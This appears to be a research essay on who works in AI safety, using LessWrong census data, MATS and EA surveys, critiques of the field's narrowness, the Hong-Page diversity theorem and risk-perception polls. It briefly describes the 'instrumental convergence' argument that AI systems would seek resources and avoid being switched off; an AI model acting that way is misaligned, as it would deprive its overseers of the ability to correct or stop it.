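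Religion is the hardest trait to compare because neither the official statistics nor the developer surveys cover it. The closest substitute for data on academic researchers is a 2009 Pew survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It found that 41% believed in neither God nor a higher power, while 78% of LessWrong respondents were atheists. However, the Pew sample came from an American society, and many of the scientists worked in fields far from computing.

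The number of programmers on LessWrong cannot by itself explain why the site is so atheist. In the 2024 census, 214 of the 275 people who answered the religion question were atheists. Even if all 154 people in computing were atheists, the other 60 atheists would still make up about half of the remaining respondents.

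## How closely do people working on AI safety resemble census respondents?

People who work on AI safety are about as young as LessWrong census respondents and, like them, are mostly men. But the share of women is more than twice as high among people now entering the field as among respondents, and most people in the field don't name LessWrong as a main influence on their careers.

Most respondents in 2024 were men (81.3%), most were white (77.9%) and most worked or studied in computing (57.7%). If these traits are unrelated, only about 37% of respondents have all three, so these figures don't establish that most respondents are white male programmers. Even if most were, it wouldn't follow that white male programmers shaped AI safety.

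The rest of the argument needs four assumptions:

1. Respondents resemble the forum's users.
2. Users resemble the people who write most of what the others read.
3. Those writers resemble the field's early researchers and funders, or were the same people.
4. The early researchers and funders resemble the people who work in the field today.

### From respondents to writers

The census describes committed users better than casual readers, but even among committed users, influence is concentrated in a few people. In 2024, 207 respondents gave their karma, with a median of 89 and a mean of 1,161. Five of them had more than 10,000 each, which together made up at least a fifth of the total. In the census percentages, each of them counts the same as someone who has never posted.

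Nobody seems to have published the gender, age or occupation of the forum's most-read writers. Anyone with the raw data could compare the 32 respondents who had more than 1,000 karma with the rest, but that group is so small that the margin of error on its share of men would be about 14 percentage points.

### The early field

Two organisations did much of the early work, and both are older than LessWrong. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, initially to speed up the creation of advanced AI. Within a few years he concluded that advanced AI would probably be dangerous, and the institute turned to that problem. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival. The institute, which the university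 closed in 2024, also sponsored LessWrong's predecessor, Overcoming Bias.

The forum therefore grew out of the field at least as much as the reverse. The first census took place nine years after the Singularity Institute opened, so it can't describe the people who started the institute.

The first large donors had made their money in technology. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, backed the Singularity Institute from the mid-2000s. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and became a regular donor. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) then became the largest funder. It gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, came from charity evaluation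 and had published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong in 2012.

The AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI had people working on safety by 2016. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, a year before LessWrong opened. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano led much of the early safety research. Amodei trained as a physicist and later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano was a theoretical computer scientist who had been posting on LessWrong since 2010.

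Some early figures came to AI safety through LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser wrote the blog Common Sense Atheism, discovered LessWrong, became head of the Singularity Institute in 2011 and later worked at Open Philanthropy. Nate Soares, a software engineer, found the site's essays and was running MIRI by 2015. Others came to the field separately. Bostrom was writing about existential risk years before the forum existed, and Stuart Russell had already co-written the standard AI textbook when he started a safety research centre at Berkeley in 2016.

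The best-known early figures in AI safety were mostly men, as the census would suggest. But philosophers and academic scientists were at least as prominent as programmers, and several figures came from outside the United States (Bostrom is Swedish, Tallinn is Estonian and Legg is a New Zealander). A list of famous names is weak evidence because it leaves out most of the people who worked in the field. A proper test would need a list of everyone who worked in it before about 2015 and how each of them entered it.

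### What the census shows about work in the field

In 2024, 62 respondents (23.8%) called themselves members of the AI alignment community and another 28.8% answered "sorta", but they don't necessarily work in the field. A student who reads alignment posts could reasonably answer "yes", and a safety researcher at an AI company who dislikes the forum's culture might answer "no".

The census also asks whether people have found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community. In 2024, 34 of the 268 people who answered (12.7%) had, 12 of them more than once, and another 17 answered "maybe". The question covers jobs of every kind, so the answers don't show how many of these jobs were in AI safety.

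The argument depends on how many people in AI safety are close to LessWrong, but both figures count respondents who are close to the field. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Even if all 62 self-described members had such a job, they would be at most about 6% of the field.

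### How people enter the field

The most detailed evidence on entry routes comes from a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. It covered 217 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in longtermist causes, which aim to protect or improve the distant future and include AI safety and preventing engineered pandemics. The survey was by invitation, and most invitations went to people whom the funder or its advisers already knew and thought promising. The respondents' median age when they first came across effective altruism or related ideas was 20, and the median year was 2015.

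Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists the strongest influences on these people, including Yudkowsky's writing, Bostrom's writing, the Future of Humanity Institute, university groups for effective altruists, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. LessWrong was in a second tier. Respondents were also more likely to report bad experiences with rationalist organisations and writings than with others. Rose acknowledges that the survey could not include anyone these ideas or communities had put off completely.

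The funder ran a similar survey in 2023 with 329 people. Respondents named the four most important influences on their careers without seeing a list of options. The table shows some of the results, which Bergal (2026) published in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*.

| Influence | People naming it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
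| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| LessWrong itself (included in Lightcone) | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

Between 11% and 19% of respondents named at least one of Yudkowsky, Lightcone and Alexander, depending on how many named more than one. The three were mentioned 61 times in total.

These figures probably understate how many people in the field have read LessWrong. Someone could have read it for years and still listed a mentor, a partner, a university group and a conference instead. The sample includes people who work on risks other than AI. The funder chose whom to ask and pays for many of the programmes on the list, and one purpose of the survey was to evaluate its grants.

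Bergal also collected the career stories of eight people whose work she rated highly. Only Ryan Kidd's story mentions LessWrong. Kidd, who co-leads MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, had read the forum and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction in high school. But he did not expect human-level AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020, so it is hard to say whether someone like him "came through LessWrong". Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, had a story more typical of the group. Someone gave him Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university.

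Many AI safety researchers publish on LessWrong, which can also make the forum's role in recruitment look larger than it is. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that a LessWrong post was the most common type of publication among the fellowship's alumni (45%). Some of these alumni may never have visited the site before they started working in the field.

The best data on whether LessWrong is becoming less important come from the EA Survey, which covers effective altruists in general. The share who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong fell from 39.1% in 2014 to less than 10% in 2024. (The survey's organisers standardised the answers across years, and their 2014 figure is higher than the 31% mentioned earlier.) The share who said LessWrong was important in getting them involved fell from 44.1% to about 20% between 2014 and 2017, and has stayed there since.

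If AI safety followed the same pattern, most of the decline came before the field grew large. This is only a guess, because nobody has asked AI safety researchers the same question over a similar period.

### Who works on AI safety now

No survey has drawn a random sample of the field. The table compares the best available substitutes with the 2024 census.

| Group | Sample | Men | Women | White | Age |
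|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2024 | 279 | 81.3% | 11.7% | 77.9% (not Hispanic) | Median 31 |
| AE Studio, alignment researchers, 2024 | About 125 | 84% | About 10% | – | Most under 30 |
| AE Studio, other effective altruists, 2024 | About 250 | 60% | About 30% | – | Most over 30 |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 2,078 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75% | Median 31 |
| MATS applicants, summer 2026 | 1,373 | 66.9% | 31.3% | – | – |
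| Successful MATS applicants, summer 2026 | 107 | 71.0% | 28.0% | – | – |

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran one survey for technical alignment researchers and another for effective altruists who don't do that work. It recruited for both through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about three quarters of the alignment researchers who responded had been doing alignment research for more than a year, and about 80% had funding for it.

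The researchers look very much like census respondents in gender, but this may be partly because AE Studio's survey recruited on LessWrong, and so would tend to find people who resemble LessWrong users. One respondent wrote afterwards that they answered because of a message in the chat group of AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and that they weren't sure they counted as a researcher. The camp was short of money at the time and was one of the charities that respondents could choose. But only seven of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, so this can't have changed the results much.

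MATS applicants probably give a better picture of people entering the field, because they applied for a place rather than answered a forum post. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the gender of applicants to its last four rounds. The last column of the next table shows women among the applicants whom mentors judged good enough for a place, using an approximate measure for the first two rounds.

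| Round | Applicants who gave a gender | Women among them | Women among successful applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 517 of 878 | 24.4% | 14 of 47 (29.8%) |
| Summer 2025 | 845 of 1,454 | 27.0% | 12 of 56 (21.4%) |
| Winter 2025–26 | 700 of 1,296 | 29.3% | 21 of 68 (30.9%) |
| Summer 2026 | 1,373 of 2,210 | 31.3% | 30 of 107 (28.0%) |

Many applicants left the gender question blank, which weakens the data but can't explain the difference from the LessWrong census. Even if every summer 2026 applicant who left it blank was a man, women would still have been 19.5% of applicants. Among successful applicants who gave a gender, the gap with the census would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times.

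The gap between the MATS fellows and AE Studio's researchers, only about 10% of whom were women, is also too large to be chance. Some of it may come from the kind of work, because MATS includes policy and governance as well as technical research. AE Studio's recruitment on LessWrong and the two years between the surveys may also contribute. MATS fellows are also trainees, and women may be more or less likely than men to stay in the field afterwards. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 former fellows, most were working in AI safety, but those who had stayed in the field were probably the most likely to answer.

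MATS applicants are more academic than census respondents. In the winter 2025–26 round, 28% were in the "doctoral" category, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, while 8.8% of 2024 census respondents had a PhD. The comparison is rough because the MATS category may include people still working on a doctorate. The MATS figure for summer 2026 is 8%, but that round's education figures add up to only 75%, so missing data probably explains the drop.

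There is much less evidence on ethnicity and country. MATS tracks applicants' race but warns that most groups are small and that many people in the winter 2025–26 round left the question blank. AE Studio collected a little data on geography but left nearly all of it out of its write-up. Effective altruists are about as white as LessWrong respondents, but that doesn't show that the same is true of AI safety researchers, many of whom have never been part of either community. Safety teams at AI companies hire from among machine learning researchers, whose origins are very different from those of LessWrong's users, as the previous section described.

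### Do newer entrants differ from the founders?

Newer entrants to AI safety probably include more women than the early field did. The share of women among MATS applicants rose by seven percentage points in under two years, and a rise that large would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand. But the number of applicants more than doubled in that time, so the fellowship may have become known to different people. The share of women among successful applicants shows no clear trend.

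The change in entry routes is one likely cause of any increase. In the 2024 EA Survey, 7.7% of the 1,318 men and 3.6% of the 504 women had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, so only about 15% of the people who came that way were women, close to the share in the LessWrong census. Another 7.2% of men and 11.4% of women had first heard of it through local and university groups, so about 38% of the people who came through groups were women.

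The effect of a change in routes depends on the share of people who come through LessWrong (*u*), the share of women among them (*w*₁) and the share of women among everyone else (*w*₂):

share of women = *u* × *w*₁ + (1 − *u*) × *w*₂

In the 2024 data, *w*₁ is about 15% and *w*₂ about 27%. If both had been constant since 2014, the fall in LessWrong's share from 39% to about 7% would have raised the share of women among effective altruists from 22% to 26%. The actual figures were 22.5% in 2014 and 26.3% in 2024. The 2024 figures match automatically because *w*₁ and *w*₂ come from that year, and the 2014 match may be partly luck. The share of women was higher in between, at 29.8% in 2018 and 29.3% in 2022, so other things must have affected it too.

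The formula also suggests that LessWrong's further decline would raise the share of women by less than one percentage point, even if nobody came through the forum. Most men in the movement now arrive by other routes, which also bring in far more men than women.

Effective altruists who joined recently are more likely to be women, and less likely to be white, than those who joined early. The organisers point out that the gender pattern could also arise if women leave sooner than men. The overall share of women has not risen since 2018, which fits that explanation. If each new group had more women and they all stayed, the share should have risen. Women could leave AI safety sooner too, in which case the MATS figures would overstate women's share of the future workforce.

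Some of the field's growth has also come from people with no obvious link to the founding community. In one count of AI safety papers, that community's organisations and funders produced or funded 5 of 9 papers in 2019 but only 150 of 954 in 2026. Nine papers are too few to give a reliable percentage for 2019, but more than 80% of the 2026 papers came from elsewhere. Surveys that recruit on LessWrong or among effective altruists will miss many of the people who wrote those papers.

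## Does a narrow founding population change what AI safety works on?

The narrow founding group probably affected which problems the early field worked on, but its members' interests and funders seem to explain those choices better than their sex or ethnicity. The evidence that being narrow made the group's conclusions less reliable is weak. Polls suggest that a group more like the general public would have worried more about AI and paid more attention to harms such as job losses.

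Critics of the field's narrowness make three different claims, which need different evidence:

- The founders' background shaped their choice of problems. The best test would compare their work with that of a different group with similar information and money.
- It made their conclusions less reliable. This requires evidence of mistakes, or of a way of working that tends to produce them.
- It was unfair to the people left out. This depends on who could take part, who bears the risks and who gets a say, and it could be true even if the founders were right about everything.

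### What the critics argue

Cremer and Kemp, two researchers inside the field at Oxford and Cambridge, made the most detailed criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines transhumanism (the hope that technology will turn people into something better than human), total utilitarianism (the view that the best future has the most total well-being), and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future often matter most).

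Cremer and Kemp describe the field as homogeneous, to varying degrees, in income, ethnicity, gender, nationality and professional background, but give few figures. Their main demographic evidence is a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey shows that few women had joined the association, but it doesn't show whether women would reject its ideas, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept them. They also write that a view can be unrepresentative without being wrong. They object to relying on one unusual view when the stakes are high and the right moral theory is uncertain.

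Much of Cremer and Kemp's case is about funding. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, and more than $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute. A researcher who depends on one donor has a reason not to criticise that donor's beliefs. Cremer and Kemp said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors by writing the paper, partly because of disagreements about whether it would put funding at risk.

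The computer scientist Timnit Gebru puts demographics closer to the centre of her criticism. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), she calls effective altruism an "overwhelmingly white male group" and blames its ideology for a race to build harmful AI systems. But her explanation for that race depends on the group's beliefs and influence, and a more diverse group with the same beliefs and money could have started it too.

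Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later wrote a paper about those beliefs. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper, which traces much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) to Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. Supporters of the first tried to control who had children, while supporters of the second hope to improve people through technology. Gebru and Torres argue that discriminatory attitudes from the first wave survive among people building AI, and that these people use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability.

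This argument from the history of ideas does not easily explain disagreements among people who hold the bundled beliefs. Some want to build advanced AI as fast as possible, while others want governments to ban it. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative.

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues rely less on the community's ancestry than on how it works today. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they study its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other. For example, a student can find the subject through a university group, read about it on a forum, get a job at an AI company and then discuss that work on the same forum. They also cite funding from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose Future Fund spread these ideas in 2022, before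 his company went bankrupt.

This argument doesn't depend on the members' sex or ethnicity. Any community could become closed if its members read the same things and applied to the same funders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses this problem by proposing rules that would require researchers to share their materials and let outsiders check their claims. Those rules could reduce the risk of closed thinking without changing who is in the field.

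In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, argue that a purely technical agenda can't deal with the dangers of advanced AI, because those dangers also depend on the institutions and people around the system. For example, a hospital could use an accurate model in a way that harms patients. A field full of computer scientists might overlook this, but the argument would apply just as well if they were more diverse in gender and nationality.

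### Did the founders' background decide the topics?

The strongest reply to the charge of narrowness is that AI safety research was never limited to the founders' concerns. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and added papers connected to 11 influential ones. They narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383 papers and sorted these by the kind of risk each addressed.

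The largest of the eight groups was about noise and outliers, such as a classifier making mistakes when its data contain errors. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", which includes papers on existential risk and on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute helped define that problem.

However, the breadth comes partly from the search terms, which matched words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Many engineers who write about robust classifiers have no connection to the community that the critics describe. The review also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum and covered only work available by 1 November 2023. It therefore shows that plenty of people made AI systems safer without sharing the founders' worries, but not what the founders and their successors would have studied if they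 had been a more varied group.

The answer also depends on what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple definition of it as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy would be central, although many safety researchers have treated it as marginal. Some people prefer the narrower use. The investor Mike Solana, quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, objected to using one term for both human extinction and the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures.

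Demographics alone can't explain why the founders chose to focus on extinction, because most people with the same profile didn't. In the 2012 LessWrong census, about 23% of respondents chose an engineered pandemic as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, and about 13% chose AI. Since even a very male, white and technical group that read Yudkowsky's essays ranked AI well behind pandemics, the field's focus must have come largely from a smaller core of writers and donors.

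Cremer and Kemp noticed that existential risk researchers were willing to restrict dangerous biological research but tended to recommend developing safe AI instead of stopping AI development. They suggest this was because these researchers want a future that includes advanced AI. That explanation was plausible in 2021. Since then, Yudkowsky's institute has campaigned for an international halt, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on training the most powerful models. The founding community has therefore supported very different policies with little change in its leaders.

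Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the research topics of men and women in the same fellowship, with the same mentors and funders. Such a comparison could separate the effect of background from the effect of funding. If the topics were similar, recruiting more women would do little to change the field's agenda unless the funders also changed theirs.

### Have outsiders reached the same conclusions?

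An argument's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, but it matters more when nobody can test the claim. Much early work on AI risk was about systems that didn't exist yet, so readers had to rely partly on the authors' judgement. The founders also worked largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that this freed them from academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

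One way to check their judgement is to see whether people from other backgrounds agree, and some did long before LessWrong existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines could come to dominate people as they became more capable. Wiener can't have got the idea from the rationalist community, though he may have influenced it.

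The best-known recent examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had expected AI smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away, and changed his mind partly because many copies of a digital model can share what each one learns. Bengio began warning about a loss of control the same year, after seeing how capable ChatGPT was.

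Neither man depended on LessWrong for his career, and both knew the technology far better than most early safety writers did. But they had some contact with the earlier arguments. One of Bengio's doctoral students, David Krueger, had worried about AI risk for years, and Bengio had read Stuart Russell's book on the subject. Both are male computer scientists, so their agreement is weak evidence that women or people in other professions would have reached the same view. And LeCun, who has much the same background, thinks these fears are badly exaggerated.

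Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they form their views independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real as if it isn't. If three experts become worried independently, the odds that the danger is real increase by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If two of them adopted the third's view, the odds only double. Hinton and Bengio fall somewhere between these cases, since they had heard the argument before but judged it with their own knowledge of the technology.

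Surveys of researchers cover many more people. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. The median estimate was 5% for most versions of the question and 10% for one. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

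The respondents are a useful comparison because AI conference authors come from a much wider range of countries than LessWrong's users, although most are also men. The survey itself is less independent, because AI Impacts began as a project connected to Yudkowsky's institute and its staff chose the questions. Only about 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. A 5% answer may also reflect reluctance to say "zero" about something so serious. The group's smaller 2016 survey also found a median of 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction, so the concern isn't just a reaction to ChatGPT.

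Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts gives a better idea of how much these worries depend on the founders' ideas. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of Yudkowsky and Bostrom's main arguments, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of them must have become concerned without learning the community's vocabulary. The sample was small, though, and "catastrophic" can cover much more than extinction.

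People with similar backgrounds can disagree widely about AI risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists on AI gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The project that first identified superforecasters had volunteers who were about 83% men, roughly the same share as on LessWrong. Selection by interest in AI seems to matter more than sex for this disagreement.

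### Do diverse groups reach better answers?

Cremer and Kemp also argue more generally that a more varied field would make fewer mistakes. They rely on a result by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page, whose paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) reports that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individual performers.

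*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how this can happen. The four possible solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each solver starts from one of them and either improves on it or gets stuck.

| Starting point | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* |
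| *b* | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| Average value | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but two copies of it are no better than one because both get stuck at *b*. Solvers 2 and 3 are each worse, but together they can go from *a* to *b* to *c*, which raises their average to 0.81. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach *d*, for an average of 1.

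The general theorem assumes that everyone agrees on how good each solution is and that nobody ever makes a solution worse. Every solver must sometimes fail to find the best answer, but whenever the group hasn't reached that answer, somebody must be able to improve on its current one. The theorem also assumes a single best solver and an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that these conditions make the theorem trivial. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, illustrates it with six solvers and a die. Roll the die 50 times and pick the matching solver each time. The resulting group will almost certainly include all six, since the probability of missing any of them is at most:

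6 × (5/6)^50 ≈ 0.0007

Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the 50 best solvers will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the same one. The first group wins because it contains everybody, including the best solver. But an employer can't hire 50 copies of one person, and real people can divide up the work.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. They arranged 2,000 random values in a circle, and each solver looked for higher values by checking three fixed distances ahead. Ten random solvers did better than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, but the teams she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness.

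Romaniega notes that other researchers have since defended the simulation, though he sides with Thompson on the theorem. Further simulations found that the best performers win when nearby solutions have similar values, as they often do in real problems, but diverse teams can win again when there are more methods to choose from. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't reliably show when.

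AI safety fits the theorem's conditions badly because its researchers disagree about what a good outcome is and often can't tell whether a new idea is an improvement. The theorem is also about diversity in how people solve problems. University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, an announcement of the research, explains that this doesn't necessarily mean differences in race, gender or age. Two men, one who studied law and one who studied biology, may think less alike than a man and a woman who took the same computer science course.

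A simpler result of Page's, the "diversity prediction theorem", is more relevant to forecasts. For any set of estimates:

(group average − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − group average)²

Suppose three people guess that a machine will manage some task in 18, 20 and 22 years, and it takes 10. Their average guess is 20, so the group is off by 10 years. Another three people guess 1, 10 and 34 years. Their average is 15, so this group is off by only 5 years, although its members' average squared error is about twice as large (219 compared with 103). One guess is too low and another is too high, so their errors partly cancel out.

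The formula shows that the real danger for a close community is that everyone may be wrong in the same direction. If early safety researchers all took their expectations from the same few essays, asking more of them wouldn't have corrected a shared mistake. Adding people with different views doesn't always help, though, because their estimates may also be further from the truth. Romaniega makes a similar point about the unequal roles of ability and diversity in the formula.

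*Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* notes that studies of real groups have found both positive and negative effects of diversity. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that diversity tends to matter more when groups estimate a quantity, and ability when they work on difficult technical problems. AI safety involves both kinds of task, so this evidence suggests that a varied group would be more useful for forecasting AI's effects than for proving a theorem about a learning algorithm.

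### Would a more typical group have worried less?

Research on risk perception, at least in the United States, has found that white men tend to fear new hazards less than other people do. This suggests that being mostly white and male did not lead the founders to exaggerate the danger.

The classic study is *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994) by James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz. They surveyed 1,512 Americans by telephone about 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, pesticides and street drugs. On average, white men rated every hazard as less risky than white women, non-white men and non-white women did. Other researchers have found this "white male effect" many times.

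The average is misleading because about 30% of the white men accounted for most of the difference. These men gave very low ratings and were better educated, richer, more conservative and more trusting of experts than everyone else. The other white men were much like the rest of the sample. In a 2007 study of about 1,800 Americans, Dan Kahan and his colleagues traced the effect to white men who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation. They argued that such men dismiss risks when acknowledging those risks would threaten activities the men value.

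The effect isn't universal either. In Sweden, Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid (2011) found no significant difference in how much risk men and women saw, although people with a foreign background saw more than native Swedes. About half of LessWrong's respondents live outside the United States, so American results may not apply to them.

None of these studies covered advanced AI, but polls on AI show the same pattern. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 47% of men and 35% of women supported developing AI. The gap was larger between people who had studied computer science or programming (58%) and those who had not (31%). By these figures, a group of male programmers should have been among the least likely to start a movement warning about AI.

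Pew Research Center has more recent figures. In 2024, it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, whom it found through conference programmes. The table shows the percentage who expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 22% | 12% |
| AI experts | 63% | 36% |

The gap among experts is the more useful one, because it compares men and women who all know the field. Suppose that a group has the same share of women as the 2024 LessWrong census, 11.7%, and that its members answer like Pew's experts. The share expecting a positive effect would be:

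0.117 × 36% + 0.883 × 63% ≈ 60%

If the experts had included equal numbers of men and women, about 50% would have expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of the American public. Sex would therefore make a noticeable difference, but a smaller one than expertise does.

A survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians by political scientists including Beatrice Magistro and Sophie Borwein suggests why women are more worried about AI. The women in it were more averse to risk and more exposed to possible job losses from AI. In an experiment about companies adopting AI, the difference between men and women disappeared when the company was certain to create more jobs than it cut. Women's greater concern seems to be largely a response to uncertainty about who will lose out.

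The public also worries about somewhat different things than AI experts do. In the Pew survey, 56% of adults were very or extremely concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of experts, and 57% were that concerned about people having less contact with each other, compared with 37% of experts. The two groups were equally concerned about biased decisions (55% each). A founding group more typical of the public would probably have given more attention to work and relationships, which were not central topics in early AI safety.

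These polls ask mainly about AI's general effects, so they can't show that a more typical founding group would also have worried more about extinction. Telling a pollster that you are worried is also different from giving up a career to work on the problem. In 2005 very few people of any background thought that superhuman AI deserved serious attention. The founders were unusual because they took ideas from science fiction and futurism literally, and that interest attracted mostly men. A more typical group might have expressed more worry about AI if asked, but might have been less likely to found an institute to study it.

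### Was it unfair to the people left out?

Low numbers of women or Black people in a field don't by themselves show that anyone treated them unfairly. Some may have had other interests, while others may have met hostility or never heard of the subject. Women's share of successful MATS applicants is close to their share of all applicants, which shows no large disadvantage for women in selection. But these figures leave out anyone the community had already put off applying.

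Cremer and Kemp's fairness argument is more about who makes decisions than who gets jobs. They argue that a small group shouldn't choose which risks everyone else has to take, even if its members are clever and well-meaning. They recommend surveys and citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question and debate it before giving their view. The few people discussing machine superintelligence on a web forum in 2009 had little need for a public mandate because they had no power over anybody. The case for consulting the public became stronger as safety researchers gained influence over governments and AI companies.

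Who has a say also affects whose harms get attention. *Whose Safety?* (2026) raises this problem with a focus on anti-Blackness. In the Pew survey, about three quarters of the experts thought people who design AI take men's views into account at least somewhat well. Only 44% said the same about women's views, and about a quarter said so about the views of Black or Hispanic adults. These answers are about the AI industry as a whole, where safety researchers are a small minority, so they don't show whether AI safety does better or worse than the companies it tries to influence.
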